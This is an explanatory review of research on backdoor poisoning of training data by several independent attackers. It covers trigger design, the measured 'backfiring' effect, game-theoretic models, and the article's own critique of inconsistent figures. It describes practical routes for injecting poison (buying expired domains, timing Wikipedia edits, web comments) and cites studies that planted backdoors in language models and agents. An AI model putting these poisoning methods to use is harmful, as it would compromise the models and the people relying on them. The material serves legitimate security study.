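# Backdoor poisoning by several independent data contributors

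## What is a backdoor attack, and why might several people attack the same training set?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered examples, called poison, to a machine-learning model's training set. The trained model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. This planted behaviour is the backdoor.

Most research on backdoors assumes a single attacker. But many people contribute to large training sets, and if one stranger can poison a dataset, others usually can too. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) studies several attackers who do not cooperate and reports that their backdoors interfere with one another, though other experiments have had different results.

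### One attack, step by step

The studies that involve several attackers build on a method from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its simplest version uses MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that normally classifies them with 99.5% accuracy.

The attacker first chooses a trigger, here a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so none of them activates the backdoor by accident. The attacker then copies a random selection of training images, lights the pixel in each copy, and gives the copies a false label, such as 5 for an image of a 1. This is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The network trains on the copies along with the original training set. Because a marked 1 differs from an ordinary one only in that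 pixel, the network can match both labels only by learning to use the pixel, and Gu and colleagues found filters in its first layer that respond specifically to the trigger. The attacker can then light the same pixel on a new image of a 1, and the network classifies it as a 5.

Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The network failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of marked images, and its error on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so someone testing it on ordinary digits would see nothing wrong. They also attacked a traffic-sign network, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note, and it classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

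Their attacker also ran the training, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. Someone who only contributes data has to rely on settings somebody else picked, but the attack still usually works when there is only one attacker. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) had a lone attacker contribute poisoned data to a model that a separate party trained. Across four image datasets, the model gave the attacker's label to between 89.8% and 100% of marked test images.

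Attacks that use false labels are called dirty-label attacks. The labels are a weak point, because anyone who looks at a 1 labelled "5" can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct and puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. For instance, the attacker might light the pixel on genuine 5s so that the network learns to treat it as a sign of a 5. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the poisoned data would pass a human check of its labels. The kind of attack needed depends on who labels the data. Datta and colleagues let contributors label their own, so their attackers don't need clean-label attacks.

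### What the numbers measure

Suppose a defender, the party that pools the contributions and trains the model, wants to classify photographs into ten classes. The defender supplies 20,000 clean photographs and five outsiders supply 6,000 each, so the pool holds 50,000. One outsider stamps a small red square, her trigger, on 1,200 of her photographs and labels them all "bird". After training, she adds the square to 1,000 new photographs, none of them of birds, and the model classifies 870 of them as birds. It correctly classifies 9,200 of 10,000 photographs without any trigger.

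| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | Poisoned fraction of one contributor's own data | 1,200 / 6,000 = 20% |
| Poison share | Fraction of the whole training set that one attacker has poisoned | 1,200 / 50,000 = 2.4% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target label | 870 / 1,000 = 87% |
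| Clean accuracy | The model's accuracy on inputs that carry no trigger | 9,200 / 10,000 = 92% |

An attacker sets her own poison rate, but the model trains on the whole pool, so the poison share is the better guide to how much of her poison it meets. Datta and Shadbolt call the poison share the "real poison rate". If the defender supplies a fraction V of the pool, N attackers split the rest equally, and each has poison rate p, then

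poison share = (1 − V) × p / N

which in the example comes to 0.6 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.024.

In Datta and colleagues' 2021 experiments, "poison rate" has a broader meaning than in the table. It sets the fraction of images an attacker poisons, the size of the region the trigger occupies, and how densely altered pixels fill that region. An attacker who raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore poisons more images with a far larger trigger. Datta and Shadbolt instead set the trigger's size separately.

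An ASR also needs a baseline. If the test photographs had included birds in the normal proportion, a model with no backdoor would have scored about 10%, because a tenth of the photographs would show birds. On a ten-class problem tested that way, an ASR near 10% means the backdoor is not working, but not that the model is answering correctly. In the example, the model did not label 130 of the marked photographs "bird", but it may have given any number of them another wrong label, such as "truck" for a cat. Detecting those errors requires a separate count against the true labels.

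### Who can get at a training set

Much of the early literature assumed that the attacker could get poison into the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images, for $60.

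That small fraction of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. In a local trial, they replaced only 1,000 images, choosing web addresses whose fixed captions already suited their purpose. A model they trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time. The trial used no trigger, so it is better evidence about access to training data than about backdoors.

Their other route was Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers and instead publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot process works through the articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before an article's turn stays in that snapshot even after editors undo it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way. They thought the estimate was conservative about timing, but they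 expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below it.

One attacker using either route doesn't stop others from using it. The images in LAION-400M are hosted on 5.6 million domains, and when one person buys a lapsed domain, the other lapsed domains are still for sale. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a squatter who was serving advertisements.

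An attacker can poison text training data through something as ordinary as a comment box. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several large training corpora, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poison in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything live, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for an open training corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters. Together, these figures mean that an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.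 To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting can manage that, though it would still take a lot of work.

Smaller and more selective datasets have their own vulnerabilities. Companies often buy fine-tuning examples for language models from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although researchers have studied the practicalities of this much less. Some people run many fake accounts on crowdsourcing platforms. Firms that pool their records to train a shared model mostly accept each other's data without checking it.

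Unrelated people already put bad data into the same archives, though so far without triggers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of generative AI have built and deployed. Some of these tools are tarpits, such as Nepenthes, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The study found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a released training dataset. More would probably get through cleaning. Poison Fountain's code passed a public curation pipeline 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for real source code, even though two-thirds of the code documents that Zhang and colleagues audited by hand were defective.

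These parties vary in how independent they are. Owners of many websites can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain's feed, but a single developer runs the feed, so all the poison has one origin. (Futurism, relying on a source who spoke to The Register, reported that the project's members work for major US AI companies.) Nightshade's users are closer to being separate attackers. Artists use it to alter their own pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them, and they downloaded it 250,000 times in five days, though that count doesn't measure how many altered pictures ended up in a training set. All of these tools either waste crawlers' time or make models worse at ordinary requests, and none of them plants a secret trigger.

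The evidence for triggered backdoors comes from laboratories. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a production model. Since then, the range of things a backdoor can do has grown. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on a corpus containing 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. That experiment had one attacker. That several attackers will plant secret triggers in one real training set is still a forecast, though a reasonable one given how many people can reach the data.

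### The selfish-attacker model

Datta and Shadbolt describe the situation as a game with a single round, N attackers and one defender. Each attacker prepares a private dataset, poisons part of it and hands it over. The defender trains one model on the whole pool, and the attackers then try their triggers on it. An attacker chooses the trigger, its size, the poison rate and the target label, knowing only its own data and its own method. Its payoff is its own ASR. If f is the trained model, Xᵢ the set of test inputs carrying attacker i's trigger, and yᵢ that attacker's target label, then

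payoff of attacker i = share of inputs in Xᵢ to which f gives the label yᵢ.

Another attacker's success affects attacker i's payoff only if the other's poison changes how the model responds to i's trigger. Such a change is called interference, whether it helps or hurts i. Datta and Shadbolt add that an attacker prefers a low poison rate to stay inconspicuous, but the payoff does not include this preference.

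The defender can inspect all the data but does not know which examples are poisoned. It can choose the type of network and add a defence. Its payoff is one minus the average of the attackers' ASRs, so it can score well even when one attack succeeds completely. If nine attackers fail completely and the tenth succeeds every time, the defender still scores 0.9. A triggered photograph that the model misclassifies also counts in the defender's favour, as long as the wrong answer is not the one the attacker wanted, but Datta and Shadbolt also report accuracy against the true labels.

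In the formal game, each attacker optimises its choices against everyone else's. An attacker with no information about the others has little basis for doing this, and in the basic experiments every attacker uses preset values. The selfish attacker is this simpler kind, which maximises only its own attack success rate (ASR) and neither adapts to the other attackers nor coordinates with them.

Real attackers could adapt or collude, both of which the model rules out. The model has only one round, so an attacker whose backdoor fails cannot try again with more poison. Wikipedia's snapshots and Common Crawl's archives are released repeatedly, which would give real attackers that chance. They could collude by agreeing on a trigger or a target label.

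Several accounts could also belong to one attacker, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that data collectors may set quotas for each user, and that an attacker who wants a larger share of the data must create and maintain more accounts, at a cost that grows roughly with the amount of data compromised. Suppose all five outsiders in the bird example were the same woman, using the same red square and label each time. The defender would still count five contributors, but the model would learn one backdoor with a poison share of 12%, instead of the five backdoors at 2.4% each that five strangers would have planted.

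The model also assumes that every contribution reaches training intact. This is reasonable for pooled company records but much less so for comments scraped from the web.

Experiments differ in how much data each attacker has. With a fixed pool, the attackers divide a set amount of data. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, for example, the defender supplies 40% of the data and the attackers split the other 60% equally. At the poison rate in the bird example, a lone attacker would then have 6,000 poisoned photographs, one of five attackers would have 1,200, and one of a hundred would have 60. With a fixed individual budget, each attacker has the same number of poisoned examples, say 1,200, however many others join.

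## What happens to each attacker's success as more selfish attackers join?

Two studies from the University of Oxford were the first to test this, and both found that the average attacker did far worse when others were also attacking. In 2021, Datta and colleagues had attackers divide a fixed pool, so each had less poison as others joined. In January 2022, Datta and Shadbolt instead gave each attacker a fixed individual budget. Both studies used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In each study, a lone attacker made the model assign the target label to about 90% of marked photographs. With 100 attackers, the average was 9.3% in the first study and 12.1% in the second, compared with 10% for random guessing.

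Datta and colleagues named this drop in success the backfiring effect. The two studies agree that each attacker's success falls as more attackers join, but their figures are much weaker evidence of how fast it falls and why, partly because some of the figures contradict each other.

### Attackers who divide a fixed pool

Datta and colleagues ran their games on both MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The defender supplied 40% of the pool and trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, for 50 passes over the data.

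If every attacker had used the corner patch from the original BadNets attack, their triggers would have overlapped. Datta and colleagues therefore generated a separate trigger for each attacker, made of randomly placed pixels in random colours. Each attacker held back a fifth of their images from the pool, and the experimenters added the trigger to all of these to measure the attack success rate (ASR). With only one attacker present at a time, the first five CIFAR-10 triggers each had an ASR between 85.0% and 91.6%, so each of them worked on its own.

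With every attacker at a poison rate of 0.2, the averages were as follows.

| Attackers | CIFAR-10: mean ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | MNIST: mean ASR | MNIST: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 89.4% | 45.0% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 88.6% | 15.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 79.2% | 8.6% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 74.5% | 5.1% | 68.1% |

These figures don't lie on a straight line, although Datta and colleagues write that the average ASR "decreases linearly" with the number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, the average fell by 47 percentage points when the number of attackers rose from one to two. Another drop of that size would have brought it to zero with three attackers, but it was still 22.3% with five.

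Up to ten attackers, each attacker's success rate (ASR) falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of attackers. Dividing the lone attacker's 92.5% by 2, 5 and 10 gives 46.3%, 18.5% and 9.3%, and the measured values are 45.4%, 22.3% and 12.7%. The MNIST figures follow the same curve about as closely but sit slightly below it. By 100 attackers the rule no longer holds. It predicts an ASR of about 1%, while the measured averages are 9.3% and 5.1%. The experiment also reduces each attacker's supply of poison as 1/N, so it can't show whether the ASR fell because attackers had rivals or because each had less poison.

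Clean accuracy also fell, by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 28 on MNIST. These losses are surprisingly large, because the attackers together poisoned only 12% of the pool, regardless of how many took part. With the other 88% of the digits correctly labelled, a network should do better than 68% on MNIST.

The individual scores seem to come from very small tests. In the games with five attackers at a poison rate of 0.2, all ten individual ASRs (five on each dataset) are multiples of one sixtieth, allowing for rounding, such as 3.3%, 11.6% and 18.3%. So are many of the scores from smaller games. The most likely reason is that Datta and colleagues tested each of these attackers on about 60 images. The paper gives no test-set size, and the split it describes would have left each attacker with well over a thousand. If this inference is right, the worst of the five CIFAR-10 attackers succeeded on 2 images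 and the best on 11, and luck could account for much of that difference.

Chance variation of that size cannot explain a larger discrepancy. Datta and colleagues report twice on a game with four CIFAR-10 attackers, all with a poison rate of 0.2 and the target label "bird". The four average 13% in one table and 48% in another, while the one-over-N curve gives 23%. The paper's standard deviations describe differences between attackers within a game, not how much an average would change if the defender retrained the model. Every average for two or more attackers is still well below what a lone attacker achieved, so it is fairly certain that success falls when others join, but the one-over-N curve only roughly describes one table.

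Datta and colleagues attribute the fall in each attacker's success to dilution, in which each trigger influences the model less as other attackers add their own features. They caution that they tested only random-pixel triggers.

### Attackers who keep a fixed individual budget

An attacker with less poison would probably do worse even without rivals, so Datta and Shadbolt gave each attacker the same amount however many took part. They based that amount on the largest game they planned to run, which had 100 attackers in their comparison of datasets. In that comparison, the defender supplied 20% of the data, and each attacker poisoned 0.44% of the whole training set, or 264 of 60,000 images.

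Datta and Shadbolt summarised each game by the mean and standard deviation of the attackers' ASRs. They chose target labels at random. Their triggers were much denser than a corner patch because each pixel had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random value. They again trained a ResNet-18, this time stopping when its error levelled off, after about 30 passes through the data.

Besides CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the experiments used SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and STL-10, a smaller set of photographs of objects. All four have ten classes. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation between attackers.

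| Dataset | ASR, 1 attacker | Mean ASR, 100 attackers | Validation accuracy, 1 and 100 attackers | Marked images given their true label, 1 and 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 27.5% ± 22.2 | 99.7%, 99.7% | 10.4%, 10.5% |
| SVHN | 98.1% | 12.3% ± 19.1 | 92.1%, 91.9% | 9.9%, 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% ± 14.0 | 84.5%, 84.6% | 13.0%, 15.5% |
| STL-10 | 100.0% | 12.6% ± 15.4 | 95.4%, 71.9% | 10.9%, 10.0% |

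This is stronger evidence for interference than the 2021 result. A lone CIFAR-10 attacker reached an ASR of 89.8% with 264 images, while the average attacker in a crowd reached 12.1% with the same 264 images. Datta and Shadbolt suggest subtracting the 10 points that a model with no backdoor would score, which leaves the average attacker in the crowd with about 2 points.

Attackers' success varies widely around the average, though. On MNIST, an attacker one standard deviation above the mean would have succeeded on about half of the marked images. Datta and Shadbolt also ran CIFAR-10 games with five attackers, each with 300 poisoned images and a different target label. When the triggers covered 95% of the image, two attackers had attack success rates of 75.9% and 61.7%, while the others had 18.6%, 0.2% and 0.0%. The model would still have contained two working backdoors, although Datta and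 Shadbolt call the backfiring effect a natural defence and suggest that a defender who expects several attackers could concentrate on other problems.

A follow-up paper, *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), reports results for 25 combinations of poison rate and trigger density. A lone attacker's ASR ranged from 11.5%, with the lowest poison rate and the sparsest trigger, to 100% with the densest trigger. Across all combinations, the mean ASR was between 8.1% and 30% with ten attackers, and between 8% and 15.2% with 100. The attackers with the strongest triggers therefore lost the most. At the weakest setting, the mean for ten attackers was 12.8%, slightly higher than the lone attacker's 11.5%.

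The same follow-up reports a slower decline for a network of only 15,722 weights with no defence. The mean ASR was 39.0% with two attackers, 28.5% with five and 21.0% with ten. If ASR were inversely proportional to the number of attackers, it would have fallen to 7.8% with ten. ASR varied widely between attackers, with a standard deviation of around 20 percentage points in each game.

### What happened to clean inputs

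In contrast to the 2021 study, Datta and Shadbolt conclude that several attackers do not harm the model's performance on clean inputs. They tested this directly in an experiment where each attacker's images had a different painting style. Accuracy was low when the trigger was present and stayed high when it was absent. They do not discuss why clean accuracy had dropped so far in the earlier games.

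The validation accuracies in the table seem to support the paper's claim, except on STL-10, where accuracy fell by 23.5 points, described in the paper as a slight drop. But validation accuracy differs from clean accuracy because the defender's validation set is a fifth of the pool, poison included. An answer on a poisoned image counts as correct if it matches the attacker's false label.

This leads to a contradiction. If 100 attackers each poisoned 0.44% of the data, then 44% of the pool was poison. On MNIST, the model gave the attackers' labels to only 27.5% of marked images. Even if it had been right about every clean digit, its validation accuracy could have been at most

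0.56 × 100% + 0.44 × 27.5% = 68.1%.

The reported figure is 99.7%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a ceiling of about 61%, but the reported figure is 84.6%. Datta and Shadbolt attribute the steady validation accuracy to the small share of poisoned data, but that share was small only for each attacker, not for a hundred combined.

The pool, or the part set aside for validation, may have contained much less poison than the listed settings imply. It is also possible that the model had learned the backdoors but the experimenters measured the ASR incorrectly, which would undermine the main result. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

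### Does a failed trigger produce a random label?

Datta and Shadbolt go further than saying that the attacks fail. They say that the trigger still affects the model, but causes it to pick a label at random, so that as attackers are added

mean ASR → 1 / number of classes,

or 10% on all four datasets. They support this with a proof sketch for an unlimited number of attackers, and they extend the name "backfiring effect" to cover it. The two ideas are worth keeping apart, because attackers can lose their success without the model answering at random.

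An ASR near 10% is weak evidence that the model is choosing labels at random, because a model that ignored the trigger and recognised every picture would have the same ASR. Accuracy against the true labels is a better test. Random labels would be right 10% of the time, and in the four-dataset comparison, accuracy with 100 attackers is between 10.0% and 15.5%.

However, the model's accuracy on marked images was about the same with one attacker as with 100. With one attacker, the backdoor worked, so the model gave nearly every marked image the target label and was right only when that label was correct. With 100 attackers, the backdoors mostly failed, so the errors must have another cause. It could be random labelling, or the model could have been unable to recognise pictures that were more than half noise.

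The grid in the Datta and Shadbolt follow-up suggests that noise caused many of the errors. At the grid's weakest setting, the lone attacker's ASR was 11.5%, close to chance, so the backdoor was barely working. The model still recognised only 30.1% of the marked images. The trigger at that setting alters about a tenth of the pixels, which seems to have been enough to confuse the model without much help from a backdoor.

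With 100 attackers and the same sparse triggers, the model gave the true label to between 33% and 38% of marked images, depending on the poison rate. Random labelling would get less than a third as many right. Accuracy on marked images depended heavily on trigger density and hardly at all on the number of attackers. The follow-up presents low accuracy on these images as a side effect of backfiring, but accuracy was just as low with only one attacker.

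At the other extreme, a trigger with a density of 1.0 replaces every pixel. All of one attacker's marked images are then the same picture of coloured noise, and a trained model gives them all the same label, so each attacker succeeds either every time or never. For four of the five poison rates, ten attackers had a mean ASR of 10% with a standard deviation of 31.6 points, which is exactly the result when one attacker always succeeds and nine always fail. With 100 attackers, between eight and ten succeeded every time.

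So at this density, "random" can only mean that each trigger has a fixed label, usually not the one its attacker wanted. Something similar may happen with less extreme triggers. If the model had picked a label independently for each marked CIFAR-10 photograph, and each attacker had 100 test photographs, the attackers' ASRs would have had a standard deviation of about 3 points. In the dataset comparison, the standard deviation was 14.0. Apparently some triggers pushed the model towards particular labels, and for a few attackers that happened to be the label they wanted.

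It is odd that so many attackers failed at full density. Each supplied copies of one noise picture with one label, and a lone attacker doing this succeeded every time, even at the lowest poison rate. Ten such pictures should not be much harder to memorise than one. If the test had accidentally paired attackers' triggers with one another's labels, about one in ten would have matched by chance, and the model would also have done well on the poisoned part of the validation set. Neither paper confirms that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the experiment independently before relying on the random-label claim.

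### How the model's weights changed

Datta and Shadbolt also looked for signs in the models' weights that each attacker had planted a separate backdoor. They trained the 15,722-weight network four times from the same starting point, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers, each with about 30 poisoned images. They compared the trained networks layer by layer using cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction.

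The weights from the one-attacker game were far from the others, while those from the games with 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers were close together. To check whether this held for the most important weights, Datta and Shadbolt repeatedly removed the smallest ones until only 126 remained, and found similar distances between these reduced networks. They reasoned that if the model stored a new backdoor for every attacker, its weights should have kept changing as the number of attackers grew from 10 to 1,000. Since the weights barely changed, the model had probably stored only a few backdoors.

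That is indirect evidence, and it comes from a single trained network for each number of attackers. Datta and Shadbolt also describe the result inconsistently. In the appendix they write that the weights diverge as attackers are added, and use this to argue that different triggers have little in common. It is also surprising that the last three networks are so close, because at 30 images each, ten attackers would have poisoned 0.5% of the training set and a thousand would have poisoned half.

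## Do attackers gain by poisoning more or by coordinating?

The attackers in the basic games used preset values. The two Oxford studies also tested whether attackers who can choose their values gain by poisoning more or by coordinating. An attacker who poisoned more while the others held back gained a great deal. In the 2022 study, attackers with large triggers also nearly always succeeded if they all chose the same target label. But the two studies contradict each other about what happens when every attacker uses a large trigger and the same label, so the game-theoretic conclusions in both papers are hard to rely on.

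### Escalation

Datta and colleagues started with five attackers who all had a poison rate of 0.2 and the same target label, "2" on MNIST and "bird" on CIFAR-10. The attackers' average attack success rate (ASR) was 11.3% on MNIST and 12.7% on CIFAR-10. When one attacker doubled its poison rate to 0.4, its ASR rose from 13.3% to 98.3% on MNIST and from 10.0% to 53.3% on CIFAR-10.

In this study the poison rate also sets the trigger's size and density. If "size" means area, doubling the rate enlarged the trigger from 4% of the image's pixels to 16%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the attacker won by supplying more poison or by using a more conspicuous trigger.

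The other attackers' average success fell from 13.3% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, consistent with Datta and colleagues' statement that it weakened. On MNIST, however, the average for the other four rose from 10.8% to 11.7%, and one attacker's success rose from 13.3% to 25.0%.

When all five attackers then used a poison rate of 0.9, their average ASR was only 2.8% on MNIST and 7.6% on CIFAR-10, which Datta and colleagues compare to mutually assured destruction. They add that this much poison is no longer subtle, so a defender might find it by clustering the data. They also doubt that cooperation would help, because any member of a group could gain by betraying the rest, but they did not test this.

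Datta and Shadbolt tested escalation with 100 attackers and randomly chosen target labels. In this experiment, the poison rate did not affect the trigger. A growing proportion of the attackers raised their poison rate from 0.15 to 0.55, and then from 0.55 to 0.95. This changed the spread of the attackers' ASRs but not the average. The interquartile range narrowed once 80% of the attackers had moved to 0.55, then returned to its earlier width once all of them had. Datta and Shadbolt describe the opposite pattern in their summary, writing that uneven escalation widens the spread and even escalation narrows it.

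### Is escalation a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by escalating no matter what the others do, but if everyone escalates, they all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. The 2021 figures include three of the four numbers needed to check whether the attackers face this dilemma. Each cell below gives the ASR of one attacker facing four others, or the average across all five attackers where they all made the same choice.

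| | The other four stay at 0.2 | The other four escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker stays at 0.2** | MNIST 11.3%, CIFAR-10 12.7% | Not measured |
| **Attacker escalates** | MNIST 98.3%, CIFAR-10 53.3% | MNIST 2.8%, CIFAR-10 7.6% |

In the measured outcomes, escalating alone beats mutual restraint, and mutual restraint beats mutual escalation. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that an attacker who holds back while the other four escalate does worse than under mutual escalation, which yields 2.8% on MNIST and 7.6% on CIFAR-10. If that attacker does better, the game is chicken, and the best reply when the others escalate is to hold back.

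The closest evidence comes from the attackers who stayed at 0.2 when one rival moved to 0.4. Their 3.7% on CIFAR-10 fits a prisoner's dilemma, and their 11.7% on MNIST fits a game of chicken. Neither result is a good substitute for the case where one attacker stays at 0.2 and four rivals move to 0.9, because those four would add far more poison than one rival at 0.4. The attacker who moved alone also went only to 0.4, while the group went to 0.9, so the bottom row of the table mixes two different moves.

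Five attackers who hold back barely beat the 10% baseline, so they have almost nothing to lose by escalating. A selfish attacker therefore has good reason to try it, whichever game they are playing. The main deterrent would be the risk of detection, which the payoff leaves out.

### Sharing a target label

In experiments by Datta and colleagues, two attackers succeeded more often when they shared a target label. When they switched to two different labels, their average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 49.2% to 30.0% on MNIST and from 52.5% to 37.6% on CIFAR-10. Attackers who want the same output might be expected to help one another, since their poison pushes the model in the same direction. Yet Datta and colleagues suggest that sharing a label hurts attackers, because each one's trigger makes the others' a weaker sign of the shared class.

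When four attackers on CIFAR-10 switched from a shared target label to separate ones, their individual ASRs fell from 45.0–53.3% to 14.8–24.5%. But the paper also reports an incompatible average of 13% for four attackers who all target "bird", and compared with that figure, separate labels would have raised ASRs. The two-attacker result is more reliable because the paper's two sets of shared-label figures roughly agree in that case.

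In 2022, Datta and Shadbolt found a much larger effect in CIFAR-10 games with five attackers at three trigger densities. These are the averages of the individual ASRs they report:

| Trigger density | All labels different | Two attackers share a label | All labels the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14.6% | 17.5% | 38.2% |
| 0.55 | 6.6% | 20.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 31.3% | 19.4% | 98.4% |

At a density of 0.55, the five attackers' attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 1.8% to 14.6% when they used different target labels and from 89.3% to 97.6% when they used the same one. Partial agreement did little to help the two attackers who shared the label "deer" at that density. Their ASRs were 16.4% and 8.3%, while an attacker outside the pair reached 62.2%.

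Denser random triggers are also more alike. Datta and Shadbolt measured the cosine distance between the first attacker's trigger and each of the others, where 0 means two patterns point in the same direction and 1 means they have nothing in common. The average distance fell from 0.88 at the lowest density to 0.28 at the highest. Datta and Shadbolt suggest that the model learned some part of the pattern that all the triggers shared.

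Their games with 100 attackers fit an even simpler explanation. Suppose the model learns only that an image contains an attacker's noise, cannot tell whose noise it is, and gives each label as often as the attackers used it. If 20 attackers want each of five labels, every attacker should succeed 20% of the time. If 40 want "deer" and 20 want each of three others, the average should be

0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 28%,

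and if all 100 want "deer" it should be 100%. The measured averages were 20.4%, 30.8% and 99.8%. Unfortunately, the suspected mix-up of triggers and labels in the tests would produce the same three numbers, so these games don't rule it out.

A simple control would be to stamp the test images with fresh noise that no attacker had planted. If the model still classified them as deer, the hundred attackers would have created a single backdoor that anyone could use. An attacker could then contribute no poison and rely on everybody else's, which social scientists call free-riding. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the study of free-riding in collective action back to Olson. The chance to free-ride would give attackers a reason to poison less rather than escalate.

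The shared-label result also conflicts with the 2021 finding of mutual destruction. In both studies, five attackers gave CIFAR-10 images the same target label and covered most of each poisoned image with random pixels. In the 2021 study, each attacker poisoned about 10.8% of the pool, and their ASRs were between 6.7% and 8.3%. In the 2022 study, each poisoned 0.5%, and their ASRs were between 91.8% and 100%. It is hard to see why about twenty times as much poison would make the attack fail. Under the 2021 settings, more than half the pool was noisy images labelled "bird", so a model that had learned anything from them should have classified noisy images as birds.

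Datta and Shadbolt do not discuss the discrepancy. The 2022 result is more plausible. If it is right, the bottom-right cell of the escalation table is wrong, and attackers who share a label may not face a dilemma.

### Making the triggers dissimilar

If similar triggers with different labels confuse the model, attackers might do better by making their triggers as different as possible. Datta and Shadbolt tested this by applying a different random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, to the same random pattern for each attacker. The cosine distances between the resulting triggers were close to 1.

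The attacks still failed. At a density of 0.55, the average success rate was 10.5% for five attackers using different labels, 14.8% for five using the same label, and 23.8% for 100 using the same label. Datta and Shadbolt conclude that coordinating on dissimilar triggers is futile.

Another explanation is that these triggers were too faint. In the paper's formula, the matrix multiplies the trigger's mask pixel by pixel. The entries of a random 32 × 32 orthogonal matrix are mostly smaller than 0.2 in absolute value, so most marked pixels would move less than a fifth of the way towards the trigger's colour, or slightly away from it. An ordinary random trigger replaces each marked pixel completely.

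The accuracy figures support this. At the highest density, the model recognised about 10% of images marked with ordinary random triggers, but between 56.1% and 58.9% of those marked with dissimilar ones. Datta and Shadbolt checked that ordinary random triggers work for a lone attacker, but they report no such check for dissimilar triggers, so the higher accuracy could be due to the dissimilarity or to weak triggers.

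### The defender's reply and the claimed equilibrium

Sharing a label worked well only while the defender did nothing. Datta and Shadbolt then had the defender use backdoor adversarial training, which they chose because it was the weakest of the four defences they had tested. In this defence, the defender stamps its own random triggers on half of its images but keeps their true labels, which teaches the model that noise is not a reliable sign of any class. The table gives the average ASR of five attackers at a density of 0.55.

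| Triggers | Labels | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All different | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| Random | Two share | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Random | All the same | 93.7% | 27.4% |
| Dissimilar | All different | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Dissimilar | Two share | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Dissimilar | All the same | 14.8% | 8.8% |

Datta and Shadbolt use these results to derive a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the equilibrium they report, the attackers use random triggers and the defender uses a defence, which gives the attackers an average ASR of 20.3 and the defender a payoff of 79.7. Datta and Shadbolt also report that if the attackers could agree on one label as well, their average ASR would rise to 27.4 and the defender's payoff would fall to 72.6.

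The 20.3 is the average of the three random-trigger results under the defence (15.4%, 18.1% and 27.4%). Attackers would get this payoff if they used each label arrangement equally often, but they could do better by always sharing a label. So if the attackers act as a single player, (20.3, 79.7) is not an equilibrium of the game in the table. The equilibrium is (27.4, 72.6), because no other row gives the attackers more while the defence is on, and the defender would lose heavily by turning it off.

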